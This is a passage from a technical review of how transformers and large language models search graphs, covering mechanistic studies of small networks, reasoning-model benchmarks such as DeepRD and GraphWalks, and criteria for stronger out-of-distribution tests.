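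The same study shows that a network's final answers may not show how it reached them. The networks apply one block of layers repeatedly, and training rewarded only the final answer to an eight-step walk. When Wu and colleagues decoded an answer after every pass through the block, they found that one network advanced about one node per pass on some walks and about two on others.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as an edge, from a network's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it.

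### A network that learns to search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well transformers search graphs, then analysed the internal workings of the same networks. Each problem lists the edges of a DAG and names a start node and a goal reachable from it. The network must output the next node on a path to the goal. With the edges 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, start 8 and goal 6, the answer is 3.

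A problem's difficulty is its lookahead, the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing path from the start, whichever is shorter. Both paths are two edges long in this example, so the lookahead is 2. Without the edge 4→1, the lookahead would be 1, because the competing path would end at node 4.

The researchers drew training graphs in three ways:

- For the naive distribution, they put the nodes in order and gave each one between one and four random parents among the earlier nodes. Nearly all these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur.
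- For the star distribution, they used path-stars with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- For the balanced distribution, they first chose a lookahead L, with every value equally likely. They built a path of L edges to the goal and added competing branches of L or L + 1 edges.

At that point in the balanced recipe, every node would have exactly one incoming edge except the start, which would have none. To stop a network from using such degree cues, the researchers added a chain leading into the start and extra nodes with varying numbers of parents and children.

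The networks had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could attend to every other. They trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. The table gives percentage accuracy on new graphs. The last row gives the accuracy, estimated from the balanced recipe, of a network that picks one of the start's branches at random.

| Training graphs | Naive test | Star test | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
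|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 31 | 40 | 43 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 84 | 67 | 53 | 49 |
| Random branch | – | – | 21 | 25 | 32 | 42 | 42 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

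The network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on its own distribution, but from lookahead 5 onwards it did about as well as choosing a branch at random. Its accuracy rose from 26% to about 50% as lookahead increased only because longer branches leave room for fewer of them, which makes a random choice more likely to be correct.

With balanced training, the network was at least 96% accurate at every lookahead. When the training examples went no higher than lookahead 12, the network still did well at 13 and 14, but its accuracy then fell quickly and was close to chance by 17. The network trained on star graphs handled 20-step searches but was only 65% accurate on naive graphs, most of which need one or two steps, so its ability to search far ahead on one type of graph did not transfer to another.

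### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Larger graphs were much harder for the networks to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 starting points for each maximum graph size. After 236 million examples, almost none of the runs with the largest graphs, which had about 50 nodes, had reached 99.5% training accuracy.

Wider networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with 0.9 million to 60 million parameters needed about the same number of examples, with no clear trend. Decoder-only networks with rotary position encoding had the same difficulty, as did networks given the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

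The abstract's claim that increasing scale will not lead to robust search goes beyond the evidence, which covers small networks and limited training. According to the paper's own conclusion, much larger models might behave differently.

Having the network write out its steps helped with depth but not with graph size. In one version, the network predicted the next node of a depth-first search. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total computation increased. In the other version, the network first chose a visited node that still had an unvisited neighbour, then named the neighbour. This also became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

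Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction shows why a few layers are enough for depth-first search. Their training succeeded with the first layer already in place at the start, so it does not contradict the difficulty here.

### Reconstructing the computation

To find out how the successful networks searched, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that starts without a candidate algorithm. For each input, it works as follows:

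1. Run the network and record its attention weights and its answer.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final position to zero, and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the chosen answer by more than 0.4, mark that operation as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, also marking operations that noticeably affect the important ones in the last layer.
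4. For each important operation, replace a node's name in the input with an unused name, or erase a token's position. If this changes the match between the two positions that the operation connects, the operation depends on that name or position.
5. Work upwards from the first layer, where each vector holds only its own token and position. Accept an operation only if earlier accepted operations have already brought in everything it depends on. Discard operations that never contribute to the output.

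The researchers then looked for an algorithm they call path merging. Each node's vector holds the set of nodes that can be reached from it within some number of steps. In every layer, the node copies the set held by a node at the far edge of its own set. The table follows node A in the chain A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I:

| Layer | A's set before | A copies from | That node's set | A's set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
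| 1 | A | B | B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | B | B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | A to C | C | C, D, E | A to E |
| 4 | A to E | E | E to I | A to I |

All the other nodes do the same in parallel, so C already holds two further nodes for A to use in layer 3. The reach doubles with each layer, as in repeated squaring of the adjacency matrix, so six layers could cover 32 edges. The sets can also record which nodes lead to a given node.

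An input counts as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries that node's information to the final position. A merge is maximal if the two sets it combines are the largest available at that layer. If C's set contained only C and D in layer 3, A would reach D instead of E, and the merge would not be maximal.

| Training graphs | Lookahead tested | Inputs explained | Maximal merges | Accuracy |
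|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 19 | 92% | 86% | 98% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 99% | 74% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 16 | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 19 | 84% | 78% | 50% |
| Naive | 5 | 88% | 23% | 26% |

For the network trained on all lookaheads, the method explained at least 92% of inputs at every lookahead tested. For an untrained network, it explained at most 5%, so the method does not find merges in a network regardless of training.

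However, the network can still answer an explained input incorrectly. At lookahead 5, the naive-trained network had 88% of its inputs explained but only 26% correct, so on at least about 62% of inputs the merges were present and the answer was wrong. The measure shows that information about the path reached the final position. The argument that the network used this information to search also depends on near-perfect accuracy, which only the balanced training produced.

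The partial merges are a plausible but unproven explanation for why the network's search extends only slightly beyond lookahead 12. With maximal merges, five layers would cover 16 edges. But a six-layer network trained on shorter searches can solve them even when some merges are less than maximal, so training does not push it to learn maximal ones. The share of partial merges alone does not determine how far a network can search, because the network trained on all lookaheads searched 20 steps even though 14% to 31% of its merges were also less than maximal.

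### Backward chaining in trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a different algorithm in a network trained on a similar task. The network, which had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, was trained to write out the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the exact path on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

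For each edge, the first layer copies the name of the source node to the position of the target node. A probe could read the whole edge there with a perfect score after this layer, but not before it. The same layer also copies the goal to the final position.

Each of the five layers after the first climbs one edge. If the final position holds the goal G, the next attention head finds the edge that ends at G and copies its source, say F. The head after that finds the edge that ends at F. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. With five such layers, the network can trace back five edges from the goal and identify which child of the current node lies on the path to it.

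This account makes a precise prediction: the output of the head in layer ℓ should depend only on which node lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. The researchers tested it with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs for which the hypothesis predicts no difference. They replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that height. The score is

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

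where L_model is the network's normal loss, L_random the loss from guessing and L_scrubbed the loss after the swap. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five edges the score was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than an ablation would give, because it tests what each head passes on as well as whether the network needs it.

On longer paths, the network also traces other parts of the tree in parallel, using positions that hold nothing the task needs, such as commas. It then joins these pieces to the path traced back from the goal. Replacing the vectors at those positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but a large effect beyond that.

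The network also has a shortcut. Its last two heads raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children. A leaf that is not the goal is a dead end, so when one child is a leaf and the other isn't, the network can choose between them without searching. The shortcut doesn't help when neither child is a leaf. It works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with a long path has few branch points.

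The model therefore reaches 99.7% accuracy by combining backward chaining, the joining of partial paths and a rule about leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on shuffled edge lists but examined the mechanism in detail only for prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards.

Searching one edge per layer is much slower than the doubling that Saparov and colleagues report. Both methods give correct answers on short searches, so those answers would not show which method a network was using.

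### A shortcut that the test set missed

In a graph neural network, each node has a vector that the network updates using only the vectors of its neighbours, so the design already makes information follow the edges. Such a network can still learn a shortcut. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, trained one to compute shortest distances from a source node. The standard method, Bellman–Ford, repeats the update

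d_v ← min over neighbours u of (d_u + w_uv),

where d_v is the current estimate of v's distance and w_uv the weight, or length, of the edge from u to v. The network had two layers, enough for two updates. It trained on a few graphs of at most six nodes, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and the test graphs had up to 200 nodes.

The researchers looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour. To avoid a separate run for each of the 18,240 connections, they used attribution patching, which estimates all the patching effects at once from the gradients. They then built the circuit from complete routes between input and output. It had ten connections, the number that theory predicts for Bellman–Ford. These ten were sufficient for this task, with a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. They were also necessary,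 since removing them raised the error to about 21,871.

He and colleagues then trained a network to predict reachability as well. It scored 100% on the reachability test. Its circuit had 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for distances, because the network calculated reachability from distance:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 · D,

where D is the network's internal value for the distance. The score is positive, meaning "reachable", when D is below about 9.04. Reachability does not depend on edge weights, but this rule does. If all the weights in a graph were large enough, D would pass 9.04 for nodes next to the source, and the network would call them unreachable. The test set evidently contained no such cases. Reading the circuit exposed the rule and also indicates which new inputs would make it fail.

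### Checking a single step

The examples so far concern graphs in the prompt or the network's input. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, study a graph stored in the weights, using the path-writing task from *ALPINE*. They added training examples in which a correct partial path ends with a step to a node with no edge from the previous one. The network has to output a special abort token after such a step.

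Adding a score for the previous node to a score for the current node cannot separate edges from non-edges in general, although such a sum is enough for a ranking. Suppose p→i and q→j are edges, but p→j and q→i are not. Let f be the previous node's score and g the current node's score. The scores of the two edges add up to f(p) + g(i) + f(q) + g(j), and so do the scores of the two non-edges, so no threshold can put both edges on one side and both non-edges on the other. The network has to combine the two nodes non-additively, which the MLP can do.

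Feng and colleagues tested this on one-layer networks with two attention heads, trained on six 300-node graphs. They cut correct paths short and added an invalid step to a node from which the target was still reachable, which ruled out a dead end as the reason for aborting.

| Change to the network or input | Probability of aborting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Main head can't attend to the previous node | 0.089 |
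| Neither head can attend to the previous node | 0.008 |
| Different previous node, which makes the step valid | 0.001 |
| MLP output set to zero | 0.000 |

The fourth row is the most informative because changing only one token of the input makes the step valid. The abort signal then almost vanishes, as it should if the network checks whether those two nodes share an edge. In a separate measurement, nearly all the difference between valid and invalid steps appeared in the MLP's output, which is consistent with the argument about sums.

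The network decides correctly here because it has memorised the edges. The training data contained one error example for every correct path, and 20 paths for each pair of endpoints, so it probably included most of the missing edges too. The check is also local, so it detects a step between unconnected nodes but not a valid step in the wrong direction. When Feng and colleagues restarted the network after every abort, the larger models returned paths with an invalid step 0.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for models without abort training.

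### Inferring a hidden common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, study how networks use evidence rather than how they follow edges. Their data come from three forks of the form Y₁←X→Y₂, called contexts, each with its own symbols. Each variable is either + or −. X is + half the time, and each effect matches X with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. The network receives one symbol for each variable, in random order, and predicts the next symbol.

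If the two effects come first, the network has to infer their common cause, X. By Bayes's rule, a positive effect adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds that X is +, and a negative effect subtracts λ. With p = 0.8, one positive effect makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Two make them 16 to 1, or about 94%, and two effects that disagree leave them even.

The researchers trained 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters. In one context, they removed X from the training data whenever it came after both effects. The remaining data showed how each effect alone relates to X in that context, but never how to combine them. In the held-out cases, the networks' predictions were far closer to Bayes's rule than a random baseline was, though their error was about ten times the average over all positions.

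The mechanism explains both the success and the shortfall. The networks represent + and − along roughly the same direction in every context, so unfamiliar combinations produce evidence along a familiar direction. Attention then averages the two symbols. Opposing effects cancel, as they should, but two effects that agree give the same average as one. However, the averaged vector is shorter because the parts that identify the variables partly cancel. Layer normalisation, the last step before the output, rescales every vector to a standard size, which enlarges the evidence when there are two effects.

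In the held-out context, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other two contexts. The enlargement was too small, and the log-odds fell short of 2λ.

Mohammadpour and Franke also artificially added evidence along the shared direction. The predictions for X and for the effect not yet seen changed together, closely following the relation Bayes's rule requires. This makes it likely that a single internal value represents the network's estimate of the cause and that both predictions depend on it.

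The generalisation is real but modest. The training data contained all the symbols and each effect's separate link to the cause, so the network extended a shared operation to a new combination without having to work out the roles of new symbols. The result also does not show that the network had identified X as a cause, because the chain Y₁→X→Y₂ implies the same independences as the fork, and symbols in random order cannot distinguish them. The authors acknowledge this limit.

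### What a found circuit leaves open

Analysts' choices affect what they find. The reconstruction by Saparov and colleagues uses three thresholds. With other values, different operations would count as important and the share of inputs explained would change. The untrained control guards against a method that finds path merging everywhere, but it does not show that the thresholds are right.

Several different circuits may also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was 1. They found many circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms each got a perfect score on the standard causal test. This suggests that patching is better at ruling out an algorithm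 than at showing that a network uses one particular algorithm and no other.

Most of the networks in these studies are far smaller than current language models. The largest exception is Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned on sentences about people passing a letter to one another. Exchanging attention weights gave the predicted answer in 71% of cases, and exchanging whole outputs did so in 94%. The method can therefore work at that size on a narrow task, but this does not show that larger models learn the same algorithms without such training.

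The algorithms also cover only a limited number of edges. Backward chaining covers five in a six-layer network, and the two-layer Bellman–Ford circuit covers two. A network can run a correct procedure within its limit and rely on something else beyond it, as the rule about leaves shows. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that, on some inputs, their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

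Evidence from familiar inputs can miss such heuristics. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string had both equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and proper nesting, or had neither. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few used only the first bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half the negative cases there wrong.

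Attention patterns on familiar strings usually predicted which rule a network would follow on new ones. Ablations were less reliable predictors. The effect of removing a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on new ones, and some heads whose attention patterns tracked nesting suppressed the nesting rule. A circuit found in a graph network using training-like graphs therefore needs to be checked again on graphs where a shortcut would give a different answer.

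## Large language models tested on graphs written in the prompt

The circuits found in small networks follow a limited number of edges in a single pass through the layers. A large language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, because it generates each token in a new pass that can use everything written so far. If the model writes down each node it reaches, each pass has to find at most one edge, which small transformers trained on written searches can do with a few layers.

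The difficulty is then getting every step right. A search across 200 edges takes 200 correct lookups in a list that may have thousands of entries, and the model must also track which branches it has already tried. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer, do this much better than earlier language models.

### Frontier models on GraphWalks

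OpenAI's GraphWalks test fills the prompt with a directed graph whose nodes have random-looking names. In one task, the model has to list every node exactly N steps from a starting node. This calls for a breadth-first search, which finds all the nodes one step away, then all the nodes one step from those, and so on. In the other task, the model has to list a node's parents, which are the nodes with an edge pointing to it, so it never has to follow one edge to another.

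Several major releases from the second half of 2026 came without scores on such a test. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives long-context scores only for finding particular items in a long text. The model scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic listed only one long-context test, rebuilding computer programs, for Claude Opus 5 in July and again for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Better retrieval should make each lookup more reliable, but these results do not show how well the models chain lookups.

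In June 2026, Anthropic did publish GraphWalks results, for Claude Mythos 5 and three other models. The scores are F1 in per cent, so a partly correct list earns partial credit:

| Task and prompt length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
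| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 found parents almost perfectly but lost about nine points on the search, so most of its errors there came from having to do many lookups in sequence. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less reliable because Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI's announcement, but changed the scoring and clarified the question for its own models.

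The shortcuts that worked on Yes/No questions can't easily explain these scores. Always giving the same answer scores poorly when the output is a list of names, and counting a node's edges does not identify which nodes lie several steps away. A model that scored 91% must have followed many edges correctly.

### Searches of up to 800 steps

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, looked for the point at which reasoning models fail. Their benchmark, DeepRD, adapts Saparov and colleagues' method for controlling lookahead, the depth of search needed to choose the first step.

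As in the original recipe, the competing branches are about as long as the path to the goal. The new program also keeps a graph only if exactly one path leads from start to goal. Lookahead ranges from 2 to 800 and the number of branches is 2, 4, 8 or 16, with ten graphs for each combination. The largest graphs have more than 12,800 nodes.

The tests covered two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all four. A path exists in every problem, so models received credit only for giving the whole path correctly, not for just answering Yes.

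All four models scored well at small lookaheads, but their scores fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead increased. The drop came at roughly 100 to 200 for R1 and o3-mini, and at smaller lookaheads for V3 and GPT-4o. It also came at smaller lookaheads when the graphs had more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. With ten graphs per combination of lookahead and number of branches, one correct path changes a score by ten percentage points, so the position of each drop is approximate.

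The benchmark also presents the same graphs as sentences with invented words, such as "If someone is rowzo, they are hatho", and the model only has to name the next step in a proof. The reasoning models failed at shorter lookaheads in this version, about 16 to 32, but their scores did not always fall to zero. They levelled off near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, which is what choosing a branch at random would give.

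Different scoring explains part of this contrast, since a guess can produce a correct first step but hardly ever a correct path of 300 edges. However, a model that guessed one of two branches and then followed it without error would still have found the whole path half the time, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's small networks did. The large models scored zero, so they were also failing to follow edges, or were giving up.

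### Why earlier tests looked solved

The same models did much better on an older benchmark called NLGraph. On its hardest connectivity problems, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 96%, compared with 79% for V3 and 75% for GPT-4o. In 2023, text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, had scored 83% with the best prompting method, but it only had to say whether a path existed.

The hard problems in NLGraph have at least 26 nodes, but the graphs are dense. Each possible edge is present with probability p of at least 0.3. Rameshkumar and colleagues use a standard formula for the average distance between nodes in a random graph,

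(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2,

where N is the number of nodes and γ is about 0.577. For N = 26 and p = 0.3, this gives 1.8 edges. Lookahead can't exceed the length of the path, so it averages less than two as well. In such a graph, about 93% of pairs either share an edge or have a neighbour in common. Adding nodes at the same density makes the prompt longer without making the search any deeper, so a score of 99% shows that a model can find very short paths in a long list.

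How hard a fair test should be depends on what users need. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large real-world networks and found that a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile in ogbl-wikikg2, a graph of facts from Wikidata. Most path queries on that graph would therefore fall within the range where R1 and o3-mini succeeded.

### What goes wrong in a long trace

Models may collapse on large problems because they run out of space to write. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models failed on large puzzles, and Lawsen replied that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason each response ended and found that V3 and GPT-4o did hit length limits, but R1 and o3-mini rarely did. As lookahead grew, the models wrote more at first and then less, so they were writing less on the problems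 that needed the most steps.

Other tests used chain graphs, which have no branches, so the model only has to find the next edge at each step. The chains had between 2 and 1,536 edges, listed in shuffled order. The models did much better than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on long chains. When the edges appeared in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect.

The ordered and shuffled versions have the same number of edges and require equally long answers, so neither input length nor answer length alone can explain the failures. The ordered version permits a shortcut, because copying the nodes in list order gives the right path without any lookup. The models' success on it shows that they could write out a long path, so their failures on shuffled chains suggest that the lookups are the difficulty.

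Rameshkumar and colleagues also read R1's reasoning on graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, it had missed a listed edge partway along in 15 and had overlooked one of the start's branches in 5. It invented an edge in only 2. In another 20 cases, R1 gave an incorrect path, and there it had invented an edge in 16 and missed one in 13. (One trace can contain several errors.)

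After missing an edge on the branch leading to the goal, R1 often searched the other branches correctly and concluded that the goal was unreachable. Every later step was valid for the graph as R1 had read it. The degree rule and the first-appearance rule fail differently, because they give wrong answers even when the network reads every edge correctly.

### Graph size and format

Two benchmarks from 2026 extend the tests to many other graph problems. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrAlgoBench, which uses subgraphs of 8 to 160 nodes from real networks, such as airline routes and Wikipedia links. Its nine tasks include counting the nodes within k steps of a given node and finding the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes.

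Most models scored below 50% once the graphs had more than 120 nodes. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the most common answer over repeated attempts was right in 49% of cases at 31–50 nodes, 38% at 51–80, 28% at 81–120 and 14% at 121–160. Accuracy fell less for larger models. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 96% on the search tasks at 31–50 nodes and 89% at 51–80. The answer to eight of the nine tasks is a single number, so a model may sometimes be right by luck.

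Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the description of a graph without changing the graph. Accuracy fell again, so extra text lowers accuracy even when it doesn't lengthen the search. They found that models spent much of their reasoning checking their own work, and that these checks seldom corrected anything.

Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went up to 10,000 nodes with a benchmark called GraphGym. It has 202 tasks, nearly three quarters of which combine two to four simpler problems. The models could answer in words or write a program, and the program could get the graph from the prompt or from a file. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over six families of models, with approximate prompt lengths for sparse graphs:

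| | 10 nodes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 200 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 117,000 |
| Answer in words | 66.7 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Program, graph in the prompt | 77.9 | 52.3 | 23.1 | 14.2 |
| Program, graph in a file | 77.7 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 46.3 |

When answering in words, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, fell from 83.5% to 20.2%. Some graphs took too long to generate, so not every task has a version at the larger sizes, and the columns do not cover exactly the same problems.

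Problem size affected scores far more than wording did. GraphGym presents each task once in graph terms and once as a story about an everyday situation, from which the model has to work out the graph problem. The stories lowered average scores by about two to four points, while combining four simple problems instead of posing one lowered them by 15 to 21.

A graph's format in the prompt can affect accuracy as much as its size. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same graphs in four formats: ordinary sentences, structured text, lists of each node's neighbours, and adjacency matrices. On connectivity in sparse graphs, accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending on the format. Matrices worked best for dense graphs, sentences for sparse ones and structured text for trees. Format still affected the strongest reasoning models, but less than it affected the others.

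A model whose answers change with the format of the graph is not necessarily using a shortcut. A procedure that followed the edges perfectly would give the same answer in every format, but some formats are harder to read. A tree of 100 nodes can be written as a list of 99 edges, whereas its adjacency matrix has 10,000 entries, nearly all zero. To find a neighbour in the matrix, the model must count columns.

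### Writing a program instead

When the graph was stored in a file, the models in GraphGym barely lost accuracy between 10 and 1,000 nodes. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the drop beyond 1,000 nodes to programs that ran out of time or memory. The model only has to recognise the problem and write a correct program. The program looks up the edges, so the model never has to read them.

Putting the graph in the prompt removed most of this advantage. Averaged over individual models, accuracy was 63.1% with the graph in a file and 39.0% with it in the prompt, even when the evaluators scored only the part of the program that solves the problem. Accuracy fell to 24.5% when the program also had to extract the graph correctly, which the models did only 54.5% of the time.

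Code can also make the test too easy because software libraries contain ready-made functions for standard graph problems, so a model can solve a path query by calling one. On ten-node graphs, the best model on standard tasks reached 97.8% by writing code. On less standard tasks taken from programming competitions and interviews, scores at that size were between 72.5% and 85.0%.

A program that calls a correct path-finding function gives the right answer on every graph it has the time and memory to process, so the model and program together are a structural solution. But whoever wrote the function supplied the structure. The result shows that the model can recognise a path query, but not whether it could carry out the search itself.

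### Models tuned on graph problems

GraphGym also tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on graph problems. GCoder, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, learned to write graph programs from examples and feedback on whether its code ran. Its training included tasks similar to the simpler ones in GraphGym, yet it scored well below the original Llama at every graph size.

GraphWiz, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, learned from worked solutions written in words. It beat its base model on standard tasks, which resemble its training problems, but not on competition-style tasks. On combined tasks, it improved only on ten-node graphs, whose prompts are closest in length to its training prompts.

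We would expect this pattern if training taught the models particular kinds of problem and not a general procedure. But both models are small and old, and tuning can also damage skills that a new test needs, such as following unfamiliar instructions. More recent methods may do better. Xu and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning on synthetic graphs enabled a small model, G1, to outperform much larger ones.

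### Reading a decline with size

A model that follows a correct procedure but makes occasional mistakes will also score lower on larger graphs, which take more steps, so falling scores don't prove that a model never learned the rule. If each step is right with probability p, mistakes are independent and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the probability of a correct answer after n steps is pⁿ. When p is 99.9%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Raising p to 99.99% brings the figure for 1,000 steps to about 90%.

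The explanations predict curves of different shapes. The table gives the expected percentage of correct paths in four cases:

| | 100 steps | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses one of two branches, then follows it correctly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Makes an error on 0.1% of steps | 90 | 82 | 67 | 45 |
| Error rate starts at 0.1% and doubles whenever the graph doubles | 90 | 67 | 20 | 0.2 |
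| Runs out of space after 200 steps | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a constant error rate, accuracy declines slowly, because the number of steps has to grow about 22-fold for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%, whatever the rate. The reasoning models on DeepRD failed much more abruptly, which fits the third row best. An abrupt failure would also fit the fourth row, but R1 and o3-mini seldom reached their output limits.

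An error rate that grows with the graph would also explain the other findings. Each edge is harder to find in a longer shuffled list. On chains, the share of answers containing invented edges stayed near zero up to moderate depths and then rose sharply. Putting the edges in order, which makes the next one easy to find, removed the failures. The third row is still only an approximation, because it assumes that the model attempts every step, but the models wrote less on the largest graphs. A model can also backtrack after noticing a mistake, which the formula leaves out.

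The levelling-off at 50% and 25% in the proof version looks like the first row, but it occurs only at large lookaheads. At small lookaheads the models did much better than chance, so they seem to have searched successfully while the graph was manageable and guessed otherwise.

Averages over many tasks cannot settle the matter. In GraphGym, accuracy on graphs described in words was 66.7% at 10 nodes and 38.8% at 100. If every task needed ten times as many steps on the larger graphs and the error rate per step stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen to about 2%. The actual decline is slower because the benchmark mixes tasks that differ widely in difficulty, some of which need few extra steps as the graph grows. Even if accuracy on each task dropped abruptly, drops at different graph sizes would average out to a gradual decline.

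Rameshkumar and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models cannot generalise beyond the complexity of their training examples. The developers have not published the training data, so outside researchers cannot check whether performance drops just beyond the complexity of those examples. The results are explained at least as well by the models using a procedure that becomes unreliable on long, shuffled lists.

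## What a stronger out-of-distribution test would require

A network that follows edges but sometimes makes mistakes can show the same drop in scores as one that never learned to follow them. To tell the two apart, a test needs problems where following the edges and using a shortcut give different answers. Many existing tests change features such as chain length or names without checking whether the change makes any particular shortcut fail.

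Geirhos and colleagues give three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test: the test data must clearly differ from the training data, each problem must have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models must struggle. Graph queries already meet the second condition. The third is less useful here, because a test can be hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. One of Vashishtha and colleagues' networks failed on long node names even in three-node chains, apparently because of its position encoding. A test that every current model passes would still be informative if the known shortcuts could not solve it.

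### A stated domain, and simple rules scored on it

The domain is the set of problems a network has to get right. For path queries, it specifies the number of nodes and edges, the longest path, whether cycles can occur, how the text presents the edges and whether the list of edges is complete. The first-appearance rule is a perfect solution if the domain contains only forward chains told in order, but it is a shortcut if the domain also includes reversed ones. A stronger test would state the domain in advance so that no one could later narrow it to the problems on which a shortcut happens to work.

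The tester should then run explicit shortcut rules on the same items and report their scores next to the network's. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines because a result is not evidence of a higher ability if a shortcut can explain it, a principle they adapt from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology. For path queries, the baselines should include constant answers, the first-appearance rule, the degree rule and a search that ignores the direction of the arrows. The network's margin over the best baseline is more informative than its margin over 50%.

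*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) tested whether three language models could tell if two graphs are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of the nodes. In 400 cases, the second graph was a copy of the first with its nodes renamed. In another 400 the graphs differed, and in 300 of those they had different numbers of nodes or edges. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Llama 3.3 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 68.7%.

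Two simple rules that ignore which nodes the edges join would beat every model. Answering "isomorphic" whenever the numbers of nodes and edges match would be right on all the copies and on 300 of the 400 non-isomorphic pairs, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The copies had 5, 10, 15 or 20 nodes and the non-isomorphic pairs had 8 to 15, so answering "isomorphic" only for graphs of 5 or 20 nodes would score 75%.

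### Balanced answers at every size

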